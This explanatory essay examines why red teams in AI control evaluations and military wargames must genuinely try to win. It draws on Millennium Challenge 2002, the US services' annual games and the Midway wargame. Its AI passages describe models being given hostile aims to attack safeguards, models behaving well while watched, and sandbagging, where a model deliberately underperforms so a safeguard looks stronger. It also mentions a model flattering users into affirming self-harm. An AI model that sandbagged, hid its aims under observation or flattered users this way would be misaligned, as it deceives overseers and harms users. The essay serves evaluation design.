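# Making the adversary genuinely adversarial in AI control and red-team evaluations

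## What does a red team measure, and why does its effort matter?

Red teaming is the practice of testing a plan, a defence or a safeguard by having someone play an opponent who tries to defeat it. The military form dates from the 1820s, when two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote rules for a game of tactical manoeuvre called Kriegsspiel. By the mid-twentieth century the world's armed forces had generally accepted such games, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017). Security testers later applied the idea to computer networks, and AI developers now apply it to their models.

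The red team is the people or AI models that play the attacker. The blue team is the side whose plan, defence or safeguard is being tested. Umpires, whom wargamers also call the white cell or control, run the exercise, apply its rules and decide outcomes. Computer security has the same roles. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes the red team as a group with authority to emulate a potential adversary's attacks, and the blue team as defenders who must hold out over a significant period and in realistic operating conditions. NIST's *White Team* lists the umpires' duties, which include keeping the contest from disrupting the defender's real work, so umpires have a reason to hold the attackers back from the start.

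Some writers use "red team" more broadly. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by independent advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, also counts as red teams boards that offer a second opinion and devil's advocates who criticise an organisation's assumptions. Those groups can be useful, but they can't test a safeguard because they don't attack it.

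### Wargames, exercises and experiments

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) defines a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare in which players on opposing sides make decisions that both shape events and respond to them. A wargame doesn't move real forces, while an exercise usually involves real troops and equipment. *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), a review by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, uses this difference to distinguish the two.

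An experiment differs from both in its purpose. In the glossary to the US National Research Council's *The Role of Experimentation in Building Future Naval Forces* (2004), an exercise is for training and evaluation, while a military experiment is for discovering, testing, demonstrating or exploring future concepts and equipment. An experiment may mix actual, simulated and surrogate forces. Usage is looser than these definitions. GAO calls wargaming a form of experimentation, and the Ministry of Defence calls the US Navy's fleet manoeuvres between the world wars "live wargames".

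How much freedom a red team needs depends on the purpose of the event. Scripting means fixing events or outcomes in advance, or imposing them during play. It may do no harm when a crew is practising a drill, such as launching boats or passing orders. An experiment on a new concept needs free play, in which the red team chooses its own actions and can win, because the organisers want to know whether the concept holds up against an opponent. The American naval officer William McCarty Little wrote in 1912 that the power of wargames lay in "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room", ready to exploit any mistake. The Defense Science Board held that an experiment fails only if nobody learns anything from it, whether or not the concept works. It judged that Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US military experiment, had precluded free play and become more of a demonstration.

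An AI control evaluation tests whether safeguards would hold if the AI model they constrain were trying to defeat them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes in general terms how evaluators give models hostile aims, which the models then pursue against the safeguards. People or models have to stand in for a hostile AI because developers cannot count on having a real one to test, and a model that did have hostile aims would have good reason to behave well while being watched.

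### The highest success rate

The central difficulty is one of arithmetic. An attack strategy is a general plan of attack, which an adversary may try many times, and its attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the goal. Write *p(s)* for the success rate of strategy *s*. Let *S* be the set of all strategies open to a real adversary and *T* the smaller set that the red team tried. Then:

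true risk = the maximum of *p(s)* over every *s* in *S*

reported risk = the maximum of *p(s)* over every *s* in *T*

Since every member of *T* also belongs to *S*, the reported risk is at most the true risk. The maximum is the right quantity, rather than the average, because an adversary can choose its best option, just as a burglar who knows that the back door is open will go in that way.

Suppose a red team is testing the security of a company's payroll system. An intruder could guess passwords, which works 2% of the time, or email staff a malicious attachment, which works 5% of the time. The intruder could also call the help desk, pose as an employee who can't log in, and ask for a new password, which works 40% of the time. If the red team tries only the passwords and the emails, it will report a highest success rate of 5%, when the true figure is 40%.

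More testing of the same kind does not close the gap. If the red team sends a thousand emails and fifty succeed, the usual 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%. That interval correctly describes the uncertainty about emails, but not the chance that the red team missed a better strategy, so a narrow interval does not show that the test was thorough.

The error also leads defenders to fix the wrong weakness. Suppose the company trains its staff to spot malicious attachments, which cuts the success rate of the emails from 5% to 1%. The same red team would then report 2%, the success rate for passwords, and the company would record a fall of more than half, although the true risk is still 40%. The same error distorts comparisons between systems. Suppose passwords, emails and telephone calls succeed against a rival system 8%, 8% and 10% of the time. The rival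 is much safer, but this red team would rank it as worse, because it would report 8% for the rival and 5% for the company's system before the training.

The adversary specification, the written statement of what the attacker is assumed to know, have and be able to do, determines which strategies belong in *S*. If no plausible intruder could find the help desk's number, telephoning is not in *S* and 5% is the right answer. A red team with powers that no real adversary has can overestimate the risk, because its strategies then lie outside *S*. Small samples can also lead to overestimates, since a strategy that is tried once and happens to succeed has a measured success rate of 100%. And a real adversary who cannot rehearse may choose badly. One who picked among the three payroll attacks at random would succeed about 16% of the time. The maximum is the risk from an adversary who knows, or can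 find out, what works best, which is the prudent assumption for a safeguard against a capable opponent.

Naval wargames have both found and missed strategies that the enemy used. In 1942 the Royal Navy set up the Western Approaches Tactical Unit, whose staff used wargames to work out how a U-boat might best approach a convoy at night. According to the Ministry of Defence, the games suggested that submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships rather than firing from outside the convoy, and this proved correct. The red side had found a strategy that was already in the enemy's *S*. The US Navy's games before the Pacific war missed the kamikaze attacks. Admiral Chester Nimitz told the Naval War College in 1950 that its players had fought the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing else in it came as a surprise. He was praising the college to its face, and his claim is hard to believe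 fully, but years of play by able officers had still left out a strategy that the enemy went on to use.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, applies the same logic to AI. It states that the worst behaviour found in a safety assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst harm a model could do, so most evaluations underestimate worst-case risk. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how far GPT-4o flattered and agreed with its users, which led the model to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

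Automation makes the search faster but does not remove the problem. Several recent studies found that automated red teams find more vulnerabilities than human ones on standard safety benchmarks, and at lower cost. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, objects that a benchmark contains only harms that the developers chose in advance, so no attacker working within it, human or machine, can find other harms, however thorough the search. In a current open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), Gaikwad found that prompts in other languages exposed harms that English benchmarks missed. One model is weak evidence for a general claim about benchmarks, but the logical point does not depend on that finding.

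### What a clean result is worth

A red team that finds nothing still provides evidence about a safeguard, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the team was to find a serious hole if one existed. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a safeguard has such a hole. If a strong red team that would find it 90% of the time finds nothing, the probability of a hole falls to about 9%. If a weak red team that would find it only 20% of the time reports the same result, the probability falls only to about 44%.

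*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a general form of this argument. Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which a single result could shift someone's belief, given a fixed testing budget. The ceiling depends on how much the procedure's outcomes differ between safe and unsafe systems, and the number of successful attacks alone does not determine it. A clean result can be strong evidence. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a hundred, and the trials are independent, 300 prompts will all come back clean only about 5% of the time. If it misbehaves on one prompt in ten thousand, they will all come back clean about 97% of the time, so a clean result barely distinguishes that model from a harmless one. Kaur finds that for harms that rare, no benchmark of feasible size that only runs through its questions can supply the evidence needed.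 The bound also applies to adaptive red teams, whose advantage, if they have one, is that they are more likely to provoke a failure that exists.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* calls the rate at which models get past safeguards "a direct measure of how much real opportunity remains". This is true if the red team attacks as well as the real adversary would. Otherwise, a low rate may be due to a strong safeguard or a weak red team.

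### Four ways to fall short

In the payroll example, the red team never telephoned the help desk. It could have lacked the ability, lacked a motive, been restricted, or held back on purpose. The reported figure would be 5% in every case.

A team that lacks ability either does not think of the call or makes it and lies poorly. In the second case, the strategy is in *T*, but its measured success rate is far below what a fluent impostor would achieve. The Defense Science Board found that mock adversaries fail when they are not good enough to challenge the blue team, perhaps because they lack resources, and when they think like their own side instead of like the enemy. Ability does not always require expertise. Under a US missile-defence programme, groups of about six young officers and civilians, with recent engineering degrees and no classified information, designed and often built devices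 to defeat the defences. Several of these devices worked well enough to be demonstrated in flight tests.

A restricted team has thought of the call, but the rules forbid it. Restrictions may cover time, money, information, access or particular methods. Since the early 1970s, the US Navy has kept a standing team to look for weaknesses in its missile submarines, and the board considered that team's access to details of the submarine programme vital. The board also remarked that organisers can generally vary the level of access. Restrictions are the easiest shortfall to see from outside, because someone has usually written them down, and a reader can then give the result less weight for adversaries who would not be bound by them.

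A team without motive would have stopped after the emails because nothing depended on going further, even though another week's work would have led it to the help desk. The board's list of typical causes of failure begins with a red team that does not take its assignment seriously. Task force members who had served on red teams added that they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective.

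A team that holds back knows the call would work but leaves it out. Human red teams come close to this when, in the board's words, they become "captured" by the bureaucracy or try to work out what the sponsor really wants, though they probably do much of this half-consciously. When an AI model deliberately performs below its ability in a test, it is called sandbagging.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training helps a team that lacks ability, and better pay may help one that lacks motive, but neither helps a team whose rules forbid the winning attack. Holding back also damages the estimate more than an honest oversight does. If a red team picks two of the three payroll attacks at random, it misses the telephone call one time in three, and a second, independent team will probably include it. A team that wants the safeguard to pass leaves out the call every time because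 it is the attack that works. Extra time and money do not help, since the team still chooses which results to report.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

AI models complicate red teaming because the same model can be the subject of one test and the attacker in another. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as how many hard programming tasks it can complete. Elicitation means getting a model to perform a task as well as it can, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what the model can do and what it showed in a test.

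Suppose a model could complete 60% of the tasks in a test but, for whatever reason, completes only 30%. The test underestimates the model's capability by half. Now suppose the same model attacks a safeguard that it could defeat 40% of the time, but succeeds only 5% of the time. The safeguard seems to stop 95% of attacks when it would stop only 60% if the model attacked as well as it could, so this test overestimates the safeguard.

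Underperformance limits what an evaluator can claim about a safeguard more than what they can claim about a model's capabilities. If a model underperforms on a capability test, the evaluator can still claim that it can do at least what it did in the test. A developer who wants to know whether the model is useful can therefore tolerate some underperformance, since at worst they will promise customers too little. A developer testing a safeguard cannot tolerate an underperforming attacker, because a single stronger one can disprove the claim that the safeguard stops at least a given level of attack.

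When the capability is dangerous, both errors make the system look safer than it is, and they can reinforce each other. A developer might cite the capability test to argue that a model is too weak to defeat the safeguards, and the control evaluation to argue that the safeguards held when the model attacked them. If the model underperformed in both tests for the same reason, that one flaw undermines both arguments, so they are not independent evidence of safety.

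## What happened to the red team in Millennium Challenge 2002?

In Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military experiment, the organisers promised the red team free play, then withdrew it after red sank much of the blue fleet. US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the military services to fight together, ran the experiment from 24 July to 15 August 2002 on the orders of Congress. According to Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), it cost $250 million and involved 13,500 participants at 17 simulation sites and nine sites with live forces. The main event was a simulated war, set in 2007, between a blue staff of 350, led by Army Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, and a red team of 90, led by retired Marine Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper. Van Riper played a rogue commander who controlled more than half of a country resembling Iran or Iraq.

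The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept whose backers hoped to win campaigns in weeks instead of months. The concept rested on two other ideas. In effects-based operations, commanders choose military, diplomatic and economic actions for their combined effect on the enemy. Operational net assessment was a database and method of analysis that would let blue's staff understand the enemy as a system and predict its reactions.

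Van Riper set out his objections in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* on 12 August 2002, three days before the event ended. The Pentagon kept the report secret until 2024, when it declassified parts of it. He quoted Joint Forces Command's own analysis plan, which defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept and did not include rejection. However, *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, a DVIDS military news story from before the event, reported that General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, expected some things to fail and most to work.

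### The promise of free play

Van Riper had played the enemy for the command a year earlier, in an exercise called Unified Vision 2001. The umpires told him that blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried ballistic missiles. The blue commander had never known where they were, but the umpires assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then told Congress that the exercise had corroborated effects-based operations. When Van Riper complained, Zenko writes, someone promised him that "next year will be a free play and honest exercise". Kernan chose him to lead red again, partly because he considered Van Riper devious, and announced on the eve of Millennium Challenge that red had "the ability to win here".

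The command had other warnings. Anderson and Dilegge (2015) report in *Six Rules for Wargaming* that independent analysts had examined the concepts in smaller events and recommended scrapping them, and that the command then replaced those analysts with its own. They also say the command ignored the results of a rehearsal in which Van Riper led an adaptive red team. Anderson and Dilegge know the event well because they both worked on red teaming for it, but they are severe critics of it and not neutral.

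The umpires began limiting red before the war started. In the 17 days between the last preparatory event and the opening, red wanted to lay mines and fire missiles at American ships from unidentified merchant vessels. The umpires refused because blue could not revise its orders during that interval. Blue therefore started with a carrier group, marines and advance parties of army and air force units already in the Gulf, and red never tested whether it could keep them out.

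### The opening strike

Blue sent red an ultimatum with eight demands, the last of which was surrender, and a deadline of 27 July. The US government had recently announced a policy of pre-emptive attack, and Van Riper concluded that blue would invade however he replied. On 26 July he rehearsed an air attack over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use. Blue did not react. Early the next morning a second group of amphibious ships came through the straits, and he decided to strike first.

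Blue could intercept electronic messages, so red sent its most sensitive orders by courier and used flashing lights from control towers to launch aircraft. Red fired missiles from ground launchers, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats packed with explosives rammed the fleet. The attack overwhelmed Aegis, the radar system that tracks and tries to intercept incoming missiles. Bell later said that red had "sunk my damn navy". Zenko counts 19 ships sunk, including the carrier, in what Van Riper remembered as five or ten minutes.

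Accounts differ on how many ships red sank. OODA Loop, quoting the newsletter *Inside the Pentagon*, reports that red sank a whole fleet of 16. Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, agrees with Zenko that it sank 19. Jones is the journalist who requested the release of Van Riper's report and waited eleven years for it.

There was a much larger gap between the losses that an expert calculated and those that the umpires allowed. The expert, a retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare, had commanded a unit that teaches sailors damage control. He used the simulation's record of missile hits to judge what each would have done to the ship. His losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The umpires ruled that red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper's report, they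 based their figure on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise" (JTF is the joint task force, the blue side's command). They had worked backwards from the fleet that the rest of the schedule required. Van Riper added that the same gap between simulated results and rulings persisted for air and land forces.

Kernan ordered the ships refloated. He told Zenko he had little choice, because paratroopers and marines were waiting to carry out a live landing. Anderson and Dilegge say the organisers restored the fleet several times, taking capabilities away from red each time, until blue could compete. Zenko and Jones describe only one refloating.

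Restoring a sunken fleet need not corrupt an experiment if analysts record the first battle as a defeat before restarting, because they then learn from both rounds. Anderson and Dilegge go too far in saying that the umpires promised red this would happen and broke the promise, since the command's final report did describe how red caught blue off guard. But Jones found that the report rated the loss of an entire carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful".

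### How the organisers took over red's decisions

From the start, the umpires classed the hours from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. as "non-experimental". Because blue was short of staff and simulation operators, red could not begin a significant attack during those hours except in response to blue. The umpires changed the rule on 28 July and again at 3:40 the next morning. Under the final version, red's land forces "will not initiate combat but Blue may". Red's ships could not stalk blue ships or move within range of stationary ones.

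Zenko writes that the night rule let both sides move and barred both from attacking, but the message that Van Riper reproduced is clearly lopsided. Jones overstates the restriction on red by leaving out the hours, which makes it seem that red could no longer start combat at all. Van Riper thought the changes did little harm beyond distracting his staff for two days. He objected far more to the original ban, which took half of every day away from red.

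On 29 July the exercise director began sending operational orders straight to red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. The director said he did this because blue had "not set conditions for conducting forcible entry operations", meaning it had not cleared the way for its landing. From then on, by Van Riper's account, the director and blue's own senior mentor decided the main conditions on the battlefield. Van Riper complained to Kernan, who told him he was playing out of character. Van Riper then told his team to obey the chief of staff and stepped down as commander, six days into the event. He stayed on as an adviser for the remaining 17 days.

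The orders of 29 July show how the new arrangement worked. An air-defence battery must switch on its radar to aim, but the signal reveals its position, so a sensible defender keeps the radar off until a target is near. A message sent that afternoon listed red's batteries and set out a two-phase plan. They would first "illuminate and absorb expected BLUE strikes", and the organisers would then switch off any that blue failed to destroy. A second message that evening noted that one battery was still active near the paratroopers' route and would probably have to be turned off. It also said the marines would have a safe corridor through red's coastal missiles if they needed one. Zenko adds that the umpires forbade red to fire on blue's C-130 transport planes or its V-22s, a new troop carrier that red had been waiting to shoot down.

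Red also asked to use chemical weapons, and the organisers gave three different reasons for refusing. On 29 July Van Riper announced that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, the next day if blue invaded the mainland. The director replied that this did not fit the character the organisers had created for the red commander. On 1 August red's chief of staff asked again and was told that blue's response would involve information too highly classified for the exercise. In September Kernan told reporters that contaminated ground would have delayed live troops whose aircraft were available only briefly. All three reasons may be true, but only the first concerns what a real enemy would do. On 3 August the organisers told red that blue's senior mentor would now control the location of red's chemical weapons.

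By August the umpires were deciding outcomes as well as writing orders. On 5 August blue's planners concluded that they could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands, so the umpires told red to script a surrender on two of them, which left blue only two to attack. Van Riper saw three possible explanations for blue's shortage of force: the designers had made red too strong, blue's intelligence tool had failed to show where to concentrate its forces, or the simulation had left red with more troops than it should have had. The second would have been a finding about the concept under test. Because the umpires arranged the surrender, they lost the chance to find out which explanation was right.

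Something similar happened when blue tried to kill the red commander. Red entered his location in the simulation from 1 August, but blue's surveillance could not find him. So the umpires scripted his whereabouts each day from 5 August until 9 August, when a special-forces raid killed him as planned.

The restrictions fall into five types. The last column gives Van Riper's own rating of the damage to the assessment, where he made one.

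| Type | What happened | Organisers' reason | Van Riper's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited hours | No significant night attacks unless blue acted first | Too few blue staff and operators | Significant |
| Forbidden attacks | No chemical weapons | Character, secrecy, limited time | Significant |
| Forbidden attacks | No shooting down of aircraft bringing blue's forces | A computer could not rerun the deployment | Moderate to significant |
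| Overturned results | Umpires allowed only four ships lost | Blue needed a fleet to continue | None given |
| Dictated moves | Two islands surrendered | To focus blue's planning | Moderate alone, very significant with other scripting |
| Loss of command | Director gave red's orders from 29 July | Blue had not prepared its landing | Very significant |

Van Riper had a grievance, but he called several other defects minor, including news coverage biased towards blue. This makes his harsher ratings easier to believe.

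These types damage a test in different ways. Forbidding an attack, such as telling the intruders in the payroll example not to telephone the help desk, leaves a gap in the report that a careful reader can see. Overturning a result puts a false figure into the report, as if the intruders called and obtained a password but were recorded as having failed. Dictating moves makes the intruders do worse than an unskilled burglar would, as if they had to announce themselves at the front desk. Once the defenders' adviser helps to choose the attacks, as happened after 29 July, nobody is looking for the defence's weak points.

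### The organisers' case

Kernan defended the event at a Pentagon press conference on 17 September 2002, with Major General Dean Cash, who had directed the experiment's design. The transcript, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), is the fullest statement of their side. Kernan mainly argued that the schedule constrained blue. He had the C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours, because the services needed them for real operations after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he could land troops only in certain training areas. In a real war, blue would have waited until it had destroyed the air defences, or landed somewhere else. In the exercise it could do neither, and Kernan said Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things", which gave red an advantage that no real enemy would have.

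This is a good argument for protecting the live landing. It is less convincing for the islands or the red commander's scripted death, which came about a week after the orders that cleared the paratroopers' route. It also conflicts with the original promise of free play. If blue's troops had to land within a 36-hour window, red could never have been free to stop them, and the organisers knew about the window when they made the promise. Kernan conceded part of this when he told the reporters that he wished he had not used the phrase "free play".

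The complaint that red played out of character is harder to judge. Cash said that the organisers had worked at length on the commander's character and that some of what Van Riper wanted to do "made no sense" for such a man. The director had raised the same objection on 29 July. Van Riper replied in his August report that he had used a character written for the exercise, and that this character was clearly willing to use chemical weapons if blue's ground forces attacked the mainland. Such a character is part of an adversary specification. If both sides had agreed on one text beforehand, an umpire could have settled the argument by reading it.

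Cash also thought Van Riper had confused two jobs. In his view, an opposing force fights blue and provides the conditions for its training, while a red team attacks the ideas blue is using. He said of the concepts, "I work real hard to make it fail." But the event tested those ideas against an opponent through red's attacks on blue, so the orders of 29 July protected the ideas as well as the troops.

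Errors in the simulation helped red, perhaps decisively. The live amphibious ships had to keep to set lanes near the coast to avoid commercial traffic. The simulation copied their positions, so blue's simulated fleet suddenly appeared just off the shore, when the navy would normally have stayed beyond the horizon. Operators had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems after they began attacking civilian aircraft and vessels. Van Riper's report describes another error that stopped some of blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. When the naval expert removed every hit by an air-launched missile, he found that blue would have lost only one fewer ship. This does not refute Kernan's argument, because the missiles from boats and land launchers were still fired at a fleet that was too close and partly undefended.

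The simulation also favoured blue by letting it fire 67 more interceptors against ballistic missiles than would have existed in 2007, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a sceptical essay on a naval history blog, argues that a reset was the only sensible response to the strike, given the errors. Its author found three conflicting explanations of the fleet's loss, including a naval analyst's claim that red had cheated by making its boats appear from nowhere, and could not tell which was true. The number of ships sunk is therefore poor evidence of what speedboats and missiles would do to a real American fleet.

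There is better evidence for a different finding, that blue's warning tool failed to alert its staff to red's strike. Cash told the reporters that he could see both sides, knew the strike was coming, and wondered why blue's staff did not. Bell had sensed it, but the staff, using the tool that was supposed to warn them, "had absolutely no idea". He said of the tool, called operational net assessment, "obviously, it failed". Van Riper quoted an assessment dated 15 July that could have warned them. It described red as training to make missiles from ships and aircraft arrive almost simultaneously at a valuable American target. The misplaced ships explain why the missiles hit so many of them, but not why the staff failed to expect an attack. Blue learned of this failure in the first days, while red was still choosing its own moves.

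The most basic problem was that the organisers combined three kinds of event. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2002) noted that the Defense Department called Millennium Challenge a wargame, an exercise and an experiment, often in the same paragraph. Organisers can restart a simulation after a defeat, but they cannot easily restart an event involving 13,500 people and borrowed aircraft. Anderson and Dilegge make it their first rule never to mix the three, because so many variables change at once that nobody can analyse any of them properly. The Defense Science Board's separate report on joint experimentation (2003) was more favourable, finding that training and experimentation had reinforced each other. Both judgements can be right, because troops may learn a good deal from a landing that has to succeed, even though observers cannot tell from it whether an enemy could have stopped them. Kernan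 himself said that he would prefer to test most such concepts in simulation, where he could stop, adjust and repeat.

None of this settles whether the organisers meant to produce a particular answer. An officer trying to save a training schedule and an officer trying to save a favoured concept might have given many of the same orders. (Why sponsors tend to protect the defending side is a question for the next section.)

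### What the command admitted

The dispute became public on 16 August 2002, the day after the event ended, when the *Army Times* published Van Riper's charge that it "was almost entirely scripted" (excerpted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading*, 2008). Kernan's deputy, Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, denied that "the books were cooked", and Kernan said in September that "we did not preconceive anything".

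The command's 752-page final report, made public about a decade later, contradicts them. In a passage that Zenko quotes, the command acknowledged that red's free play was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted" and that the scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory". It also conceded that the early rule changes had caused confusion and might have given blue an advantage. These admissions matter more than anything in Van Riper's account because they came from the organisation with the most to lose by them. Yet in the report's opening summary, which the Hoover Institution reproduces, the command still described the event as "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

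We can't tell from Millennium Challenge whether organisers quietly overrule many red teams or hardly any. The public knows about this case because a retired three-star general wrote down his objections and somebody leaked his email to a newspaper. He no longer depended on the command for promotion, and a serving major in his place might have said nothing.

Some of the results did not depend much on a free enemy, because an observer could check them even if red followed a script. When the Defense Science Board reviewed the findings, it was impressed by how quickly a small group of specialists had turned an army headquarters into a joint one, and by tools that let commanders plan while in flight. It was much less persuaded by the claims for effects-based operations and operational net assessment, the ideas that most needed a thinking opponent to test them. It also complained that the command's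 presentations did not distinguish what had happened from what officers thought about it. The board could not tell from them how far, if at all, the event had played out threats to keep blue's forces out of the region, which were one of the three parts of red's strategy and included the opening strike.

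## Why do organisations let the defending side win?

Blue usually belongs to the organisation that pays for the game, appoints the umpires and writes the report. That organisation can end up protecting blue without anyone deciding to cheat. Weuve and colleagues, game designers from the US Naval War College and CNA, a research centre that works for the navy, list a preordained outcome among the ways a wargame can fail. They add that it may come about "intentionally or unintentionally". They compiled the list by recalling games that had gone wrong, then searching each part of a game, from its objectives to its audience, for further weak points. The list is therefore a good guide to how games fail, but it doesn't show how often they do.

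### How a game drifts towards blue

If the outcome of an exercise is decided in advance, a red team that plays to win disrupts it, as happened in Millennium Challenge 2002. Umpires who then restore blue's sunken ships may sincerely believe they are repairing the exercise.

Organisations can often let the defending side win without any record of it. Weuve and colleagues warn of undocumented "hand waving", in which an umpire allows an unrealistic move or blocks a realistic one and the analysts never learn of it. Robert Rubel, the Naval War College professor whose essay prompted their study, describes umpires who assume that a marine brigade can join up with its stored equipment at sea, although nobody has shown that it can. Rubel accepts that games about future equipment need some such assumptions, but he wants umpires to list them so that analysts can refuse to draw conclusions that depend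 on them.

Software can also contain errors. Rubel's college once used a simulation that gave blue's aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night, a figure that dated from before pilots had night-vision goggles. The staff found this error because it hurt blue and blue's air commanders kept complaining. Those commanders would probably not have complained about an error in their favour. If umpires investigate only the results that the home side dislikes, they will remove the errors that hurt blue and keep the ones that help it, even if every correction they make is right.

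A fixed finishing date adds to the pressure. A military game has to stop after three days, or perhaps three weeks, because the players' time is expensive. When play falls behind, the director almost always skips ahead to the next phase. The umpires then have to assume what both sides did in the missing days, and the game becomes, in Rubel's words, "a sort of story told by the umpires". A jump doesn't have to favour blue, but a sponsor who wants to study a landing needs a blue force that can still land. Rubel thought that reports rarely, if ever, mentioned these jumps. He argued that "garbage on schedule is still garbage", and suggested letting some games end unfinished and scheduling others to continue from where they stopped.

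Players also change their behaviour when they think officials from their own service or command are watching, or when they know that certain people will read the report. Most professional games therefore have a policy of not attributing remarks to individuals, but this doesn't hide which players lost ships.

After the game, the sponsor may announce that it validated the concept. Weuve and colleagues call this a conclusion without analysis, and probably a bad one, because a game can raise issues but can't settle them. Blue's victory shows that the plan survived what one red team tried on one occasion. To learn why blue won, analysts must question the players before they forget their reasons, but impatient sponsors often treat the first quick briefing as final.

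### The services' annual games

By 2001 the US Army, Navy and Air Force each ran a large annual game about future wars. Officers call these Title 10 games, after the part of US law that makes each service responsible for organising, training and equipping its forces. Haffa and Patton, who had played on both sides in all three games and served as neutral assessors, complained in *Wargames* (2001) that the services were winning their games but missing the chance to learn from them.

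Haffa and Patton's clearest case is an air force game about whether a small fighter force, flying from primitive bases, could halt an armoured advance. Research at RAND, a think tank, had suggested earlier that year that the force's anti-tank weapons might achieve only a fraction of their advertised kill rate against a clever enemy in difficult terrain. The assessors nevertheless relied on pre-game calculations that assumed a higher rate, and they did not examine whether transport aircraft could deliver enough weapons. The game's organisers found the concept workable, although according to Haffa and Patton the game had not tested it in those two areas. The assumptions already favoured blue, so nobody needed to help it during play. Haffa and Patton thought that some assessors pushed a desired outcome "unconsciously".

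In the navy's game, the blue side rarely lost an aircraft carrier. It did lose some of the air force's B-2 stealth bombers, but the game did not model stealth faithfully. In one navy game, the blue commander stayed out of the shallow water where his ships would have been most useful, because he feared mines and submarines that were not there. Blue won anyway, and the navy missed a chance to learn whether its ships could survive in shallow water.

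Haffa and Patton give no tally of wins and losses, and their article also argues for stealth bombers and submarines. They cite a contrary view from another wargame writer, Robert Killebrew, who judged that the strategic winner of all four service games in 1997 was a huge, populous country whose army endured the punishment, so Blue can win the battles in a game and still fail to win the war. Haffa and Patton's complaint is also 25 years old, which makes it evidence of how service pride can work, not of how the services run their games today.

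A defeat helps only if officials act on it. A series of tabletop games starting in 1996 showed that the Pentagon had too few of certain specialised aircraft, such as the EA-6B radar jammer, to meet one demand after another. But the defence review they were meant to inform argued that commanders were allocating these aircraft effectively. The 1999 Kosovo war then stretched them to their limits.

As a remedy, Haffa and Patton proposed that all the war colleges play the same scenario and let the other services review their decisions. They also wanted the services to test some concepts to destruction, as a carmaker might run an engine until it seizes, without changing the oil.

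### The Japanese games before Midway

The best-known story of umpires saving the blue side comes from the Imperial Japanese Navy. In early May 1942, its officers met aboard the battleship *Yamato* to war-game Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto's plan to capture Midway, a small American-held atoll, and destroy the US carriers that came to defend it. The chief umpire, Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, was Yamamoto's chief of staff.

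*Improving Operational Wargaming* (Hanson, 2016), a monograph by a US Air Force officer, describes two rulings that rescued the plan. In one, the umpire Masatake Okumiya decided that American bombers from Midway had scored nine hits and sunk two Japanese carriers, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which sank only the *Kaga*. In the other, red's carriers arrived earlier than expected and badly damaged the Japanese carriers with an attack from the flank. An umpire declared this "impossible" and removed the threat, despite the red player's tearful protests. A month later, American carriers attacked from much the same place at much the same time, and Japan lost all four carriers it had sent to Midway.

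Historians have good reasons to be careful with the story of the nine hits. It comes from a book that Okumiya wrote with Mitsuo Fuchida, another Japanese naval officer. In *Shattered Sword*, the historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully accuse Fuchida of misrepresenting events to suit his own purposes. Hanson answers that the alleged falsehoods mostly concern decisions during the battle, not the wargame. But Okumiya was the umpire whom Ugaki overruled, so he was hardly impartial. Parshall and Tully repeat the story, but they take it from Okumiya's book, so their account does not corroborate it. They also say the *Akagi* escaped unharmed, while Okumiya says she was slightly damaged. Hanson adds that Ugaki brought the *Akagi* back for the next stage of the game, but he probably means the *Kaga*, since the *Akagi* survives in both versions.

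Even if the story is true, Ugaki may have been right. Bombers at high altitude seldom hit ships, and Hanson concedes that the correction "may have been well justified". As with the complaints about night flying, the error may have been real, but the available accounts mention no case in which Ugaki corrected one at blue's expense.

The flank attack is better evidence, partly because the detail of the red player's protest comes from a different witness, the Japanese officer Masataka Chihaya. The umpire who ruled it out may also have been sincere. Yamamoto's planners assumed that the American fleet would be in Pearl Harbor when the attack on Midway began and would need three days to arrive. On that assumption, an early American attack was impossible. The umpire was wrong to use that assumption to reject a move that tested it.

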